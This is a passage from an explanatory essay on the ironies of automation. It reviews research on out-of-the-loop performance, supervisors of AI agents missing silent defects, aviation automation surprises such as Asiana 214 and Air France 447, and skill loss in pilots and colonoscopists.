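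An experiment Endsley and Kiris published in 1995 tested the effect of disengagement. Participants did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions, and some groups had more control than others. After the program failed, participants with poorer situation awareness took longer to make decisions. Those who had kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought people most likely lost awareness because they had gone from actively working out what to do to passively taking in what the program did.

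*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a later experiment in which 30 students had to eliminate coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of a screen. There were ten levels of automation, from none to complete. In half of the ten-minute trials, the students suddenly had to do everything by hand three times, for a minute each time. In the others, the experimenters froze the screen and asked the students what was happening. When the automation was running normally, the students handled the most boxes if they chose the strategy themselves and the computer helped carry it out. But *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) reported that people recovered less well from automation failures when they had not been carrying out the actions themselves,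 so the help that most improved normal performance also made failures harder to handle.

In a 2014 meta-analysis, Linda Onnasch and colleagues looked for this trade-off across 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later criticised the meta-analysis in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. Onnasch's team ranked the conditions in each experiment by how much the machine did and by how well people performed. They measured how closely the two rankings agreed with Kendall's tau, which is +1 if the rankings match perfectly and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

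| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation went with better routine performance and worse performance after a failure. Human-factors researchers call this the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall further. The trade-off was much steeper in six experiments that compared a machine that analysed information with one that chose the action. In those experiments, the degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a failure. This suggests that if an organisation may need a person to take over, it should leave some of the decisions to that person,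 even if the machine gathers and interprets all the information.

These correlations measure how consistently the conditions fell in the expected order, not how much worse people performed. Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects, so an average of −0.34 could mean a delay of a second or a wrecked plant. The −0.90 is also less reliable than it looks, because at least two of the six experiments behind it did not measure performance after a failure.

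Jamieson and Skraaning's more basic objection is that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and the trade-off almost disappears in those four. A study of air traffic controllers found no effect of the degree of automation on any of the six measures in the meta-analysis, including the two for taking over by hand. In Jamieson and Skraaning's own experiment with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator, situation awareness was better with more automation. They conclude that the meta-analysis's results may hold for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but that little evidence supports them for complex work.

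This is a good reason not to use the averages in the table to predict what will happen in a control room, but it is weaker evidence that professionals take over well. The nuclear experiment reported no result for taking over after a failure, and a zero in these rankings means only that the researchers found no statistically significant difference. A small study can easily miss a real one. Professionals may also do better because they still practise the work by hand, and Bainbridge would have expected the result if that is the reason.

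Findings on partly automated cars are mixed too. Vasta and Biondi (2025) note in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that some earlier studies found drivers looking away from the road much more often with the system on, while others did not. Drivers' own reports don't settle the matter. Endsley cites a study of Tesla drivers in which 46% believed Autopilot improved their situation awareness and 45% reported becoming more complacent. Both could be true, since a driver with less to do can look around more at some times and daydream at others. But Endsley's review of 37 studies found very little correlation between how much people thought they knew about a situation and how much they actually knew.

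### People who supervise AI agents

Companies that use AI agents rely heavily on human supervisors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, in which 74% depended mainly on people to evaluate the work and 68% ran for no more than ten steps before someone intervened. Such frequent intervention should keep supervisors involved, but it doesn't guarantee that they are checking the work.

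Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, first interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its output without careful evaluation. Some had done so deliberately because little was at stake. Others realised only afterwards, including one who found that an AI had cited a nonexistent article. The user said that failure "snapped me out of it", but the interviews left it unclear whether such renewed care lasts. People also checked less when the AI performed well, as one participant explained: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

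The team then gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes had a "silent" defect that the checks did not catch. Participants readily noticed the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, either because they ran only general checks that could not have revealed the problem or because they saw evidence of the defect and misread it.

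Unlike Mackworth's bored observers, these participants were typing, running code and giving the agent instructions. A record of their activity would have shown plenty of human involvement. Breaks and shorter shifts would probably do little to help someone who is busy but testing the wrong thing.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that the design of current agents makes supervision harder than it needs to be. The user has to judge whether each step is safe while also trying to get a task done. The agent produces plans, explanations and records faster than anyone can read them, and it keeps asking for permission to continue. People who approve such requests all day stop paying attention to them, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". They also warn of a feedback loop in which careless approvals could teach later models that poor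 work is acceptable, because developers train AI models on human feedback. Their position paper draws on other people's research and does not measure whether this feedback loop occurs.

More accurate machines don't necessarily need less supervision. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a test of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same target of 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A buyer who compared only accuracy would not have known that one system required about a third more reviewing, with the fatigue that brings.

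### Bainbridge's remedies

Alarms only partly solve the problem of wandering attention. Bainbridge wrote that operators need them for rare events that demand a quick response, "if necessary even alarms on alarms". But someone has to notice when the alarm system fails, and operators won't watch it closely if it has worked for years. Requiring them to keep a written log is not much better, since people can copy down numbers without taking in what they mean.

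Where stopping is simple and cheap, Bainbridge recommended that the process shut itself down. A claims system can do this easily because an unpaid claim can wait until morning, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop. When a process cannot stop, the right response depends on how quickly it can fail. If it can safely keep running for several minutes, an operator may have time to work out the problem. If it can fail within seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response, and Bainbridge thought nobody should build it if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Between these extremes, operators can gain time with a few actions they have practised until they can do them without thinking.

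Bainbridge suggested that operators keep in practice by controlling the process by hand for a short period in every shift. She expected some managers to find this laughable, and said they should provide simulators instead. A crude simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so operators need to practise general ways of solving problems. Training them only to follow procedures does not prepare them for situations the procedures don't cover.

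She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. A good controller keeps correcting for a developing fault, which can hide the fault until the controller reaches its limit. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine. The pilot did not realise how serious the problem was until the autopilot could no longer compensate, and the aircraft fell thousands of feet before recovering. Bainbridge proposed that the automation should also watch for unusual corrections and report them. *Looks Fine to Me* supports the general idea, since its participants did far better with failures they could see. But this remedy works only for faults the system can detect. A coding agent that delivers a silent defect has no failed test to display, and it could probably have fixed the defect if it had been able to detect it.

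Bainbridge argued that if a person has to follow a machine's decisions in detail, the machine must make them at a speed and by methods the person can follow, which may mean giving up some of the efficiency that justified the automation. Adding a few artificial failures to keep operators alert would not work, because they would then stop trusting the system. Help from a computer does not always reduce the operators' workload either. Bainbridge cited an experiment in which operators still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer's answers too, so performance fell.

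Mitchell and colleagues propose similar measures for AI agents. They say developers should add pauses at important points and help supervisors catch up on what an agent has been doing, and employers should rotate supervisors before they tire and give them time to practise the underlying work. Much of this would have been familiar to Bainbridge. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, a 2012 paper by Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, reviewed case studies from three fields and found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies she described remained. The paper used published and reported cases, so it can't show how common the problem is.

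All of these remedies cost money, and they don't get cheaper as the machine improves. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training. An organisation that leaves this training out when it calculates the savings from automation is budgeting for a supervisor who could not take over.

### When the role remains but the contribution goes

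Suppose a program makes 100 errors a year and its supervisor catches 60 of them (all figures here are invented). An upgrade reduces the errors to 10, and because the supervisor now finds so little wrong, they catch only 30% of those, or 3. The process has still improved, since 7 errors now get through instead of 40. If the errors are minor and similar, the upgrade is clearly worthwhile. But if it removed 90 trivial errors and left the 10 most dangerous, the supervisor's lapses could matter more than the improvement.

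This change would not show on an organisation chart, because the supervisor keeps the same title and formal power to intervene, and perhaps the same salary. Bainbridge observed that workers whom automation had reduced to monitoring would insist on high pay as the last sign of their old status. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. Doing so gave the operators practice they would need in an emergency, though the managers may have seen it only as disobedience.

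A manager who later reviews the role will find an expensive employee who rarely intervenes and misses much of what goes wrong. The manager may be right, and removing the employee at that point may lose very little. But the review assesses the employee in a job that people do badly, after the organisation took away the work that kept them skilled and informed. If clerks who once assessed every claim now watch software do it, their current performance can't show how much they contributed before. The organisation would have to measure that contribution before it changes their job, even if it has no plans yet to remove anyone.

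## What are automation surprises, and what do they show?

An automation surprise is an event in which automation does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator expected. It can happen even when the operator is rested, practised and paying attention. Most research on such events concerns airliners. In the 1980s Earl Wiener surveyed pilots of newly computerised aircraft and found that they kept asking three questions about the automation: what is it doing, why did it do that, and what will it do next? Nadine Sarter and David Woods investigated why pilots were asking these questions, and collected their early studies in a report for NASA, *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993).

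The question of what the automation will do next matters most for anyone who is supposed to step in, because a pilot who can't answer it can only react after the automation has acted.

### How a surprise arises

Many surprises involve modes, which are settings that change how an automated system responds to the same input. In one mode, an airliner's autopilot aims for the rate of climb the pilot has chosen. In another, it holds a speed and lets the rate of climb vary. If the chosen rate is too steep for a safe speed, the system switches to holding the speed. The switch protects the aircraft, but the rate of climb can then change sharply even though nobody has touched the controls.

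Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, conclude that surprises are most likely when a system acts without an immediately preceding instruction, its operators have gaps in their understanding of how it works, and it gives them weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. These conditions can also occur outside aviation. Suppose an insurer's software normally checks the photographs in every claim, but skips them for small claims once a storm passes a certain strength. A clerk who does not know about this rule, and whose summary screen looks the same either way, will keep signing off claims as if the software had checked the photographs.

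Feedback can be weak even when the displays show all the information. A pilot may have to combine a mode label on one screen with a target altitude on a panel and a number several pages deep in the flight computer. Woods and Sarter found that crews generally discovered a misunderstanding when the aircraft did something odd, such as flying through the altitude where they expected it to level off, rather than from these displays. By then they might have little time to recover.

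In one incident that pilots described to Sarter and Woods, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew did not change the cruise altitude in the flight computer. Much later, the aircraft stayed level when it reached the point where its display showed the descent beginning. Its speed fell from 280 knots to 190 before the pilots worked out why. When they started the descent themselves, the computer put the aircraft into a descent of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control and took the aircraft to its maximum permitted speed. The crew had originally failed to update one number, and the computer had followed its rules throughout.

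### What pilots knew about their automation

Wiener found that about 55% of Boeing 757 pilots with more than a year's experience on the aircraft were still sometimes surprised by its automation, and about 20% said there were modes and features they did not understand. Sarter and Woods put the same statements to Boeing 737-300 pilots and got similar answers. They also asked the pilots to describe specific incidents. Only 135 of the 887 pilots they approached replied, and those with an incident to report may have been more likely to reply, so the answers are better evidence of what kinds of surprise occur than of how often they occur.

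The replies contained about 200 reports of recurring problems. Of these, 28 concerned mode changes that nobody had commanded, and 63 concerned the automatic control of climbs and descents, whose calculations pilots often could not follow. Another 54 concerned data entry, mostly because the airline used three slightly different versions of the software, each with its own format. Mode confusion was therefore only part of the trouble, and the airline could have removed much of the rest by using one version.

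Sarter and Woods then watched ten crews learning to fly the 737-300. The crews mastered the basics within about three sessions, helped by what the researchers called "recipes" for standard tasks. Their later difficulties came from not understanding how the parts of the system worked together. A pilot could describe what the autothrottle, which sets engine thrust, did during a normal take-off, but could not apply that knowledge to an abandoned one.

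To test this directly, the researchers asked 20 pilots to fly an hour-long simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had considerable experience with the aircraft and six were finishing their training on it. Fewer than six had trouble with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern, but the pilots did much worse in unusual situations.

- Just before take-off, the pilots had to say how they would abandon it at 40 knots. Below 64 knots the autothrottle will push the thrust back up after a pilot pulls it to idle, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen of the 20 left out that step.
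- Seven knew no way to leave the automatic approach mode once the aircraft had locked on to the landing beams, though they might need to do so at once to avoid another aircraft. Only three knew all three ways.
- When the simulator removed the radio signal that guides the descent, some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at the right instrument. The only sign of the failure was that some symbols had disappeared.

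The take-off result is based on what pilots said they would do, and two of them said they would also hold the levers back by hand, which might have worked. Experience helped pilots remember to switch on the mode that would use the new targets they had entered. Five of the six trainees forgot at least once, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. Experience helped less in situations that seldom come up in ordinary flying, where pilots have few chances to find out that a belief is wrong.

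Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*, cite a 2007 study that Sarter led and Mumaw worked on. It tracked the eyes of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots as they flew a difficult one-hour scenario in a full simulator. The pilots watched basic readings such as speed and altitude far more than the mode indications. They often failed to confirm that a mode they had selected was active, or to notice one that had changed automatically. At other times they looked straight at the indication but did not grasp what it meant for the aircraft. Mumaw and Billman warn that gaze records can also mislead in the other direction, because people may know things they haven't looked at. So an employer who checks that supervisors have opened the right screen learns little about whether they understood it.

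The problem persisted with newer automation. Sarter and Woods (2000), in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, ran a full simulation of the Airbus A320, then among the most automated airliners. Surprises still occurred, and pilots appeared to have more opportunities to intervene late or not at all, possibly because the system acted more independently and its parts were more closely linked. The aviation psychologist Barshi, surveying the literature from 1989 to 2024, writes that people still struggle with the supervisory role.

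### How common and how serious are surprises?

Simulator scenarios are built to provoke surprises, so they can't show how often surprises happen in ordinary flying. De Boer and Hurts, in *Automation surprise*, used a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots to estimate that each pilot has about three surprises a year. The median pilot made 28 flights a month, so this is roughly one surprise in every 110 flights.

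In *Models of Automation Surprise*, De Boer and Dekker (2017) analysed the most recent surprise that 180 of these pilots remembered. In 90% of cases the aircraft never entered an undesired state, such as a wrong altitude or speed, and only one case led to damage. These figures imply that a pilot has an event worth reporting about once every three years. The survey relied on volunteers and their memories, and pilots could not report unexpected automation behaviour they had never noticed. Even so, the results suggest that surprise does not usually lead to danger.

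De Boer and Dekker asked whether automation surprises come from complacency or from the difficulty of understanding a complicated system. They reasoned that if pilots trusted the automation too much and had stopped checking it, a surprise should badly shake that trust, and an alarm or a colleague would often have to point it out. But 59% of the pilots reported no change in trust, and 89% said they had noticed the surprise themselves. The pilots also blamed excessive trust less often than they blamed a wrong input or their own lack of knowledge. De Boer and Dekker conclude that designers should deal with complexity instead of treating surprise as a failing of individual pilots.

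Their figures on causes support this less firmly than they suggest. The 12% they report for excessive trust is 38 of the 315 reasons pilots gave, and each pilot could give several. As a share of the 180 events, those 38 mentions are 21%, close to the 19% they report for lack of knowledge.

Pilots named a system malfunction in 63% of events, by far the most common answer. De Boer and Dekker reinterpret this as misunderstanding, because certified aircraft systems rarely break and a pilot who doesn't understand a mode may well think it is faulty. That is plausible, but they didn't check it against maintenance records or the events themselves. The survey also didn't measure mode confusion separately. It gives reason to doubt that surprises are usually dangerous, but doesn't show how many began with a pilot misunderstanding a mode.

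### Asiana Airlines Flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 from Seoul was approaching San Francisco in good visibility with 307 people on board. The captain flying was still gaining experience on the 777, and the instructor supervising him was on his first flight in that role. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described what followed in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

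The aircraft was too high five nautical miles from the runway. To descend faster, the pilot selected "flight level change", a mode that flies the aircraft to whatever altitude the crew has set. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, he had apparently forgotten that less than a minute earlier he had set 3,000 feet, the altitude to climb to if they abandoned the landing. The aircraft was below that, so it began to climb. The pilot hadn't announced the new mode. The NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a presentation on the investigation, places the selection just before the instructor moved the flaps, so the instructor was probably paying attention to something else.

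The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. That stopped the climb, but it also put the autothrottle into "hold" mode, which leaves the thrust where the pilot set it and does not control speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change. The pilot flying believed the autothrottle would go back to controlling speed and would add power if the speed became too low. The autothrottle had a "wake-up" feature that could add power at low speed, but it did not work in hold mode.

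An informal habit among Asiana pilots could have restored automatic speed control by accident. They would turn off both flight directors, the displays that show a pilot which way to steer, and then turn one back on. With the autopilot off, having both flight directors off at the same time would have returned the autothrottle to its speed mode, and it would have held the correct approach speed of 137 knots. But the crew never had both off at once. The NTSB found no mention of this use of the switches in the 777's operating or training manuals.

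At 500 feet the aircraft had slowed to 137 knots and was still slowing. Its engines were idling and it was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute, when about 700 would have kept it on the right path. Asiana's rules required the crew to abandon the landing. They noticed the low speed at about 200 feet. At 90 feet and 110 knots, the instructor said "speed" and added full power, but the aircraft could no longer climb away. The tail struck the seawall in front of the runway and broke off, and three passengers died.

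All three of Woods and Sarter's conditions were present. The autothrottle changed mode as a side effect of something the pilot did for another reason, the only sign was a label that nobody read, and the pilot misunderstood the system's logic. Other Asiana pilots had similar gaps in their knowledge. But surprise explains only how control of the speed was lost. The instruments showed the speed, and lights beside the runway were turning red to show that the plane was too low. NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* attributes the crew's poor monitoring to expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. It lists the probable cause as the crew's handling of the descent, the unintended loss of speed control, the poor monitoring and the late decision to abandon the landing. It lists the complexity of the automation, and Boeing's and Asiana's inadequate explanations of it, as contributing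 factors.

### Sudden hand-backs and undisclosed functions

Air France Flight 447 got into trouble when its automation stopped, whereas the automation on Flight 214 stayed on and did something the crew had not understood. Flight 447, an Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009. France's accident investigators, the BEA, found in their 2012 final report that ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. Without reliable speeds, the autopilot disconnected and left the crew to fly by hand, at night and at high altitude. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The crew never recognised the stall, although the warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

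Surprise makes even a practised response harder. In *The effect of surprise on upset recovery performance* (2017), 20 airline pilots practised beforehand, then recovered from a simulated stall once when they expected it and once when they did not. They found it significantly harder to follow the recommended steps when the stall surprised them.

The crew of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX that crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, had never heard of MCAS, flight-control software meant to push the nose down if it rose too far. Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual. A faulty sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly until the crew lost control, and all 189 people on board died. According to the Indonesian investigators' 2019 final report, another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before. They switched off the electric motor that MCAS was using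 and landed safely, without knowing what had caused the problem. Boeing told airlines about MCAS after the crash, but knowing that it existed was not enough to save the crew of a second 737 MAX, which crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019 after another faulty sensor reading, killing 157 people.

### Should designers help the pilot or replace the pilot?

Woods and Sarter regard automation surprises as failures of coordination. They think blaming either the pilots or automation as such is a mistake, because each accident depends on how the two work together. They would keep the crew, make it easier to see what the automation is doing and about to do, and spend more on training. They also argue that clumsy automation causes so few accidents because pilots and airlines have learned to work around it. One training manager told them, "The most important thing to learn is when to click it off," and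 some airlines forbid certain features.

These workarounds are another unrecorded contribution, but some of them, such as remembering when to switch off a confusing mode, are needed only because a pilot shares control with the automation.

People who favour fuller automation can make a good case from this. The hold mode that left Flight 214 without speed control was there for the pilot's convenience. Cox, who led the NTSB's work on the operation of the flight, explains that Boeing created it to give pilots more control, because on older aircraft they had to disengage the autothrottle before temporarily changing the thrust. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that Asiana argued that the autothrottle should have kept the speed up even after the pilot had put it into hold mode, and that regulators in the United States and Europe had already warned Boeing about the problem. This is an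 argument for automating one more function, though, and Asiana did not suggest flying without pilots. The NTSB called for simpler automation and for pilots to fly by hand more often.

The other two accidents support different conclusions about automation. On Flight 447, the crew could have kept the aircraft safe by holding a known nose angle and thrust setting until the speed readings came back. Engineers could program a computer to do that, so the accident is fairly good evidence for automating the response. On the 737 MAX, removing the pilots while leaving MCAS as it was would have removed the only people who could stop it. A designer could have made MCAS compare two sensors, but someone first had to realise that relying on one was dangerous. Under full automation, designers can still have mistaken expectations about how a system will behave, and they are not on board when it behaves differently.

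The A320 study raises another problem for plans to remove the crew gradually. If more independent automation gives pilots more chances to intervene too late, safety could get worse for several steps before it improved, even if the final, fully automatic aircraft were safer than today's. Evidence that pilots cope badly with a half-automated cockpit would then be a poor guide to whether to remove them.

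Studies of automation surprises would be more useful if they asked whether each surprise would still have happened without the person. Removing the pilot would also remove wrong entries and misread modes, but a failed sensor or a badly designed function would remain, and something else would have to catch it. It therefore matters what the Dutch pilots meant when 63% of them mentioned a malfunction. If De Boer and Dekker are right that the systems were mostly working, many of those surprises arose because a person was trying to follow a machine that didn't need help, but if the pilots were right, they were often the ones who noticed that the machine had failed.

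## Do people lose skills when automation does the work?

Bainbridge predicted that operators who stopped running a process by hand would lose the ability to do it, and later research partly supports this. Skills fade without practice, but some fade much faster than others. Many studies that report a loss can't show whether people had forgotten how to do the task or were just putting less effort into it.

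### Three reasons for doing worse without the tool

Suppose an insurer's claims software breaks down and three clerks have to assess claims by hand, which they all do badly. The first did the job by hand for ten years but has only watched the software for the past five, and has lost the skill through lack of practice. This is called deskilling. The second joined after the software arrived and never learned to assess a claim, which is called never-skilling. The third still knows how but has got used to skimming, because the software usually catches whatever a clerk misses.

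Although their mistakes might look identical, the veteran needs practice, the newcomer needs training from the beginning, and the skimmer may only need to realise that nothing else is checking the claims. Researchers need a different comparison to detect each problem.

| Explanation | Whom to test | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Deskilling | People who had the skill before the tool arrived | Their unaided scores before and after a long period with the tool, alongside similar people who never used it |
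| Never-skilling | Beginners | Later unaided scores of beginners assigned at random to learn with or without the tool |
| Reduced effort | Anyone who uses the tool | Unaided scores with and without a strong reason to try hard |

Timing also helps distinguish reduced effort from lost skill, because people can resume making an effort within minutes but need practice to recover a forgotten skill. Asking people how good they are is much less useful. In a study described in Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?*, 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. The pilots believed they had kept a high degree of skill, but their flying fell below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate on all five.

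### What pilots forget

In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer published an experiment that came close to a pure test of forgetting. They trained people to fly on instruments, stopped them flying for four months and then tested them again. The trainees could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of which steps they had done and working out where the aircraft was.

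Airline pilots keep flying, but automation does much of the work for them. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested whether working pilots show the same pattern. They put 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, in a full simulator and switched off different parts of the automation.

The pilots' hand-flying skills held up well. Only two of the 16 pilots ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off, yet the amount of automation made no significant difference to their errors on the arrival or the approach. During the arrival, for example, the pilots missed 7 of 48 speed targets when flying entirely by hand and 4 of 48 on autopilot. With so few pilots, the test could have missed a modest decline in skill.

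The pilots did much worse on the thinking tasks. When they had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight computer, only one completed the flight without a significant error. Four did not set the final approach course printed on their charts, and three descended below the published minimum altitude. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune a beacon correctly, so they still knew how the equipment worked, but they did not keep checking where they were and what came next, which the computer normally does for them. None of them ever practised navigating this way.

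Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the warnings. In one test, every airspeed reading in the cockpit was wrong, much like the fault on Air France Flight 447. All 16 pilots said something was wrong, and 15 worked out what it was. But 15 of the 16 also slowed down enough to set off the stall warning, and half of the pilots set it off at least four times.

No one had tested these pilots before they began using automation, so the results do not directly show that their skills had declined. Some may never have been good at radio navigation. The experiment shows a gap between two kinds of task, and the 1971 study makes forgetting a likely reason for it.

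Reduced effort may also have played a part. About every two minutes, the researchers asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their skills if they habitually follow what the automation is doing and lose them if they don't. A simpler possibility is that mind-wandering during the flight caused the errors directly, without any loss of skill.

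In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) reached a gloomier conclusion about hand-flying. They had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an approach by hand using only the basic instruments. Long-haul pilots followed the correct path less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience or time since flight school.

The two studies are compatible because they measured hand-flying differently. Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, such as straying more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude. Haslbeck and Hoermann measured the average deviation from the correct path, so they could detect pilots becoming less precise while staying within safe limits. Automation isn't the only possible cause of the difference they found. Long-haul pilots make only a few flights a month, so they would get less practice at landing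 even without an autopilot.

The finding about experience is more useful to employers. When the automation fails, what a supervisor has done in the last few months may matter more to how well they take over than 20 years in the job.

### Colonoscopy in Poland and Norway

Two studies of colonoscopy seem to contradict each other. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to look for polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI systems can now analyze the video and draw a box around anything that looks like a polyp.

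Four Polish clinics introduced an AI system for colonoscopy at the end of 2021, as part of a trial that switched it on or off according to the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies from roughly three months before the change with those done without AI in the three months after it. The 19 endoscopists averaged almost 28 years' experience. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% afterwards on days when it was off.

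Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before, during and after their use of AI. Seven were fairly inexperienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. Using AI raised this group's detection rate from 31.9% to 39.5% but did not measurably help the experienced doctors. Neither group showed a significant loss or a lasting gain after the AI was removed. Yuichi Mori, a gastroenterologist, worked on both studies.

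| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies analysed | 1,443, all without AI | 5,013, including 1,739 with AI |
| Outcome | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Unaided test after exposure | On AI-off days, while AI was in use on other days | After AI had gone |
| Detection before AI | 28.4% | Experienced 28.3%, inexperienced 31.9% |
| Unaided detection afterwards | 22.4% | Experienced 27.2%, inexperienced 36.3% |
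| Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | Experienced 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12), inexperienced 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

An odds ratio of 1 means no change, and a lower figure means doctors became less likely to find something. The interval gives the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. The Polish interval and the one for experienced Norwegian doctors overlap between 0.76 and 0.89, so a moderate loss would be consistent with both. For the Norwegians, 0.76 would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so "no significant loss" is consistent with a loss nearly as large as the one in Poland. The best single estimate, however, is a fall of about one percentage point.

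The studies also counted different things. The Norwegian study counted only polyps of at least 5 mm, so a doctor who had grown less attentive to very small adenomas would score worse in Poland but not in Norway. Some evidence supports this explanation. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed in Poland (0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after). *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a trial in which most of the extra adenomas doctors found with AI were small, so doctors who leave part of the search to AI might neglect mainly small adenomas.

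The doctors' exposure to AI also differed. The Polish doctors kept switching between working with and without AI, and may have kept waiting for the box even when the AI was off. The Norwegian doctors knew the system was gone and had time to readjust. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect wears off after the AI is removed. Each endoscopist was supposed to do at least 100 colonoscopies in the final phase, so a dip that lasted only for the first 20 or so might not have shown up in the average.

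If that is what happened, "deskilling" is probably the wrong word. The Polish doctors used AI for only about three months and still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without it. A skill built up over 28 years would be unlikely to decay that quickly with so much continuing practice. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without AI, which sounds more like reduced effort. The study had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, which might have helped to settle this.

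The fall in Poland may also have had little to do with AI. The country suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics examined patients from their waiting lists instead. The number of colonoscopies in the study nearly doubled. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but the new patients could have differed in other ways. The reason for the examination was unknown in more than a third of cases.

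This explanation is harder to dismiss because, when the AI was on in the second period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was no better than they had done without it in the first. Either using AI had harmed their performance enough to cancel out its help, or the second group of patients had fewer adenomas.

The fall was also uneven across clinics. Detection dropped from 39.7% to 27.6% at the clinic with the highest starting rate, and from 24.7% to 20.2% at the other three combined, a difference that could be due to chance. Leaving out the clinic with the largest fall is bound to make the result look weaker. But an unusually high rate also tends to come down by itself, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may have happened here.

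The Norwegian study had its own weaknesses. It had no comparison group that never used AI, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase, after AI was removed. Those three had started with the lowest detection rates, so the inexperienced group's raw rate rose in that phase partly because they did so few of the examinations. The improvement almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each colonoscopy, even though patients in the final phase were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, which should have made polyps more common.

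That could be a sign of never-skilling. These doctors had gained about 17 months of experience since the first phase but were apparently no better at finding polyps. AI might have slowed their learning, or they might already have stopped improving, as trainees in an earlier study did after about 300 colonoscopies.

Other evidence suggests that AI can help beginners learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, studied six doctors in Poland, three of whom had trained with AI and three without. In their first 1,000 colonoscopies on their own, the doctors trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also appeared to spend about a minute longer looking. Perhaps they had learned from the frequent alerts to search carefully.

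With 6,000 patients, that difference is very unlikely to come from which patients each doctor happened to see, but it could easily come from which doctors were in each group. Detection rates vary widely among trainees, and one talented or careless person in a group of three can move the average by several points.

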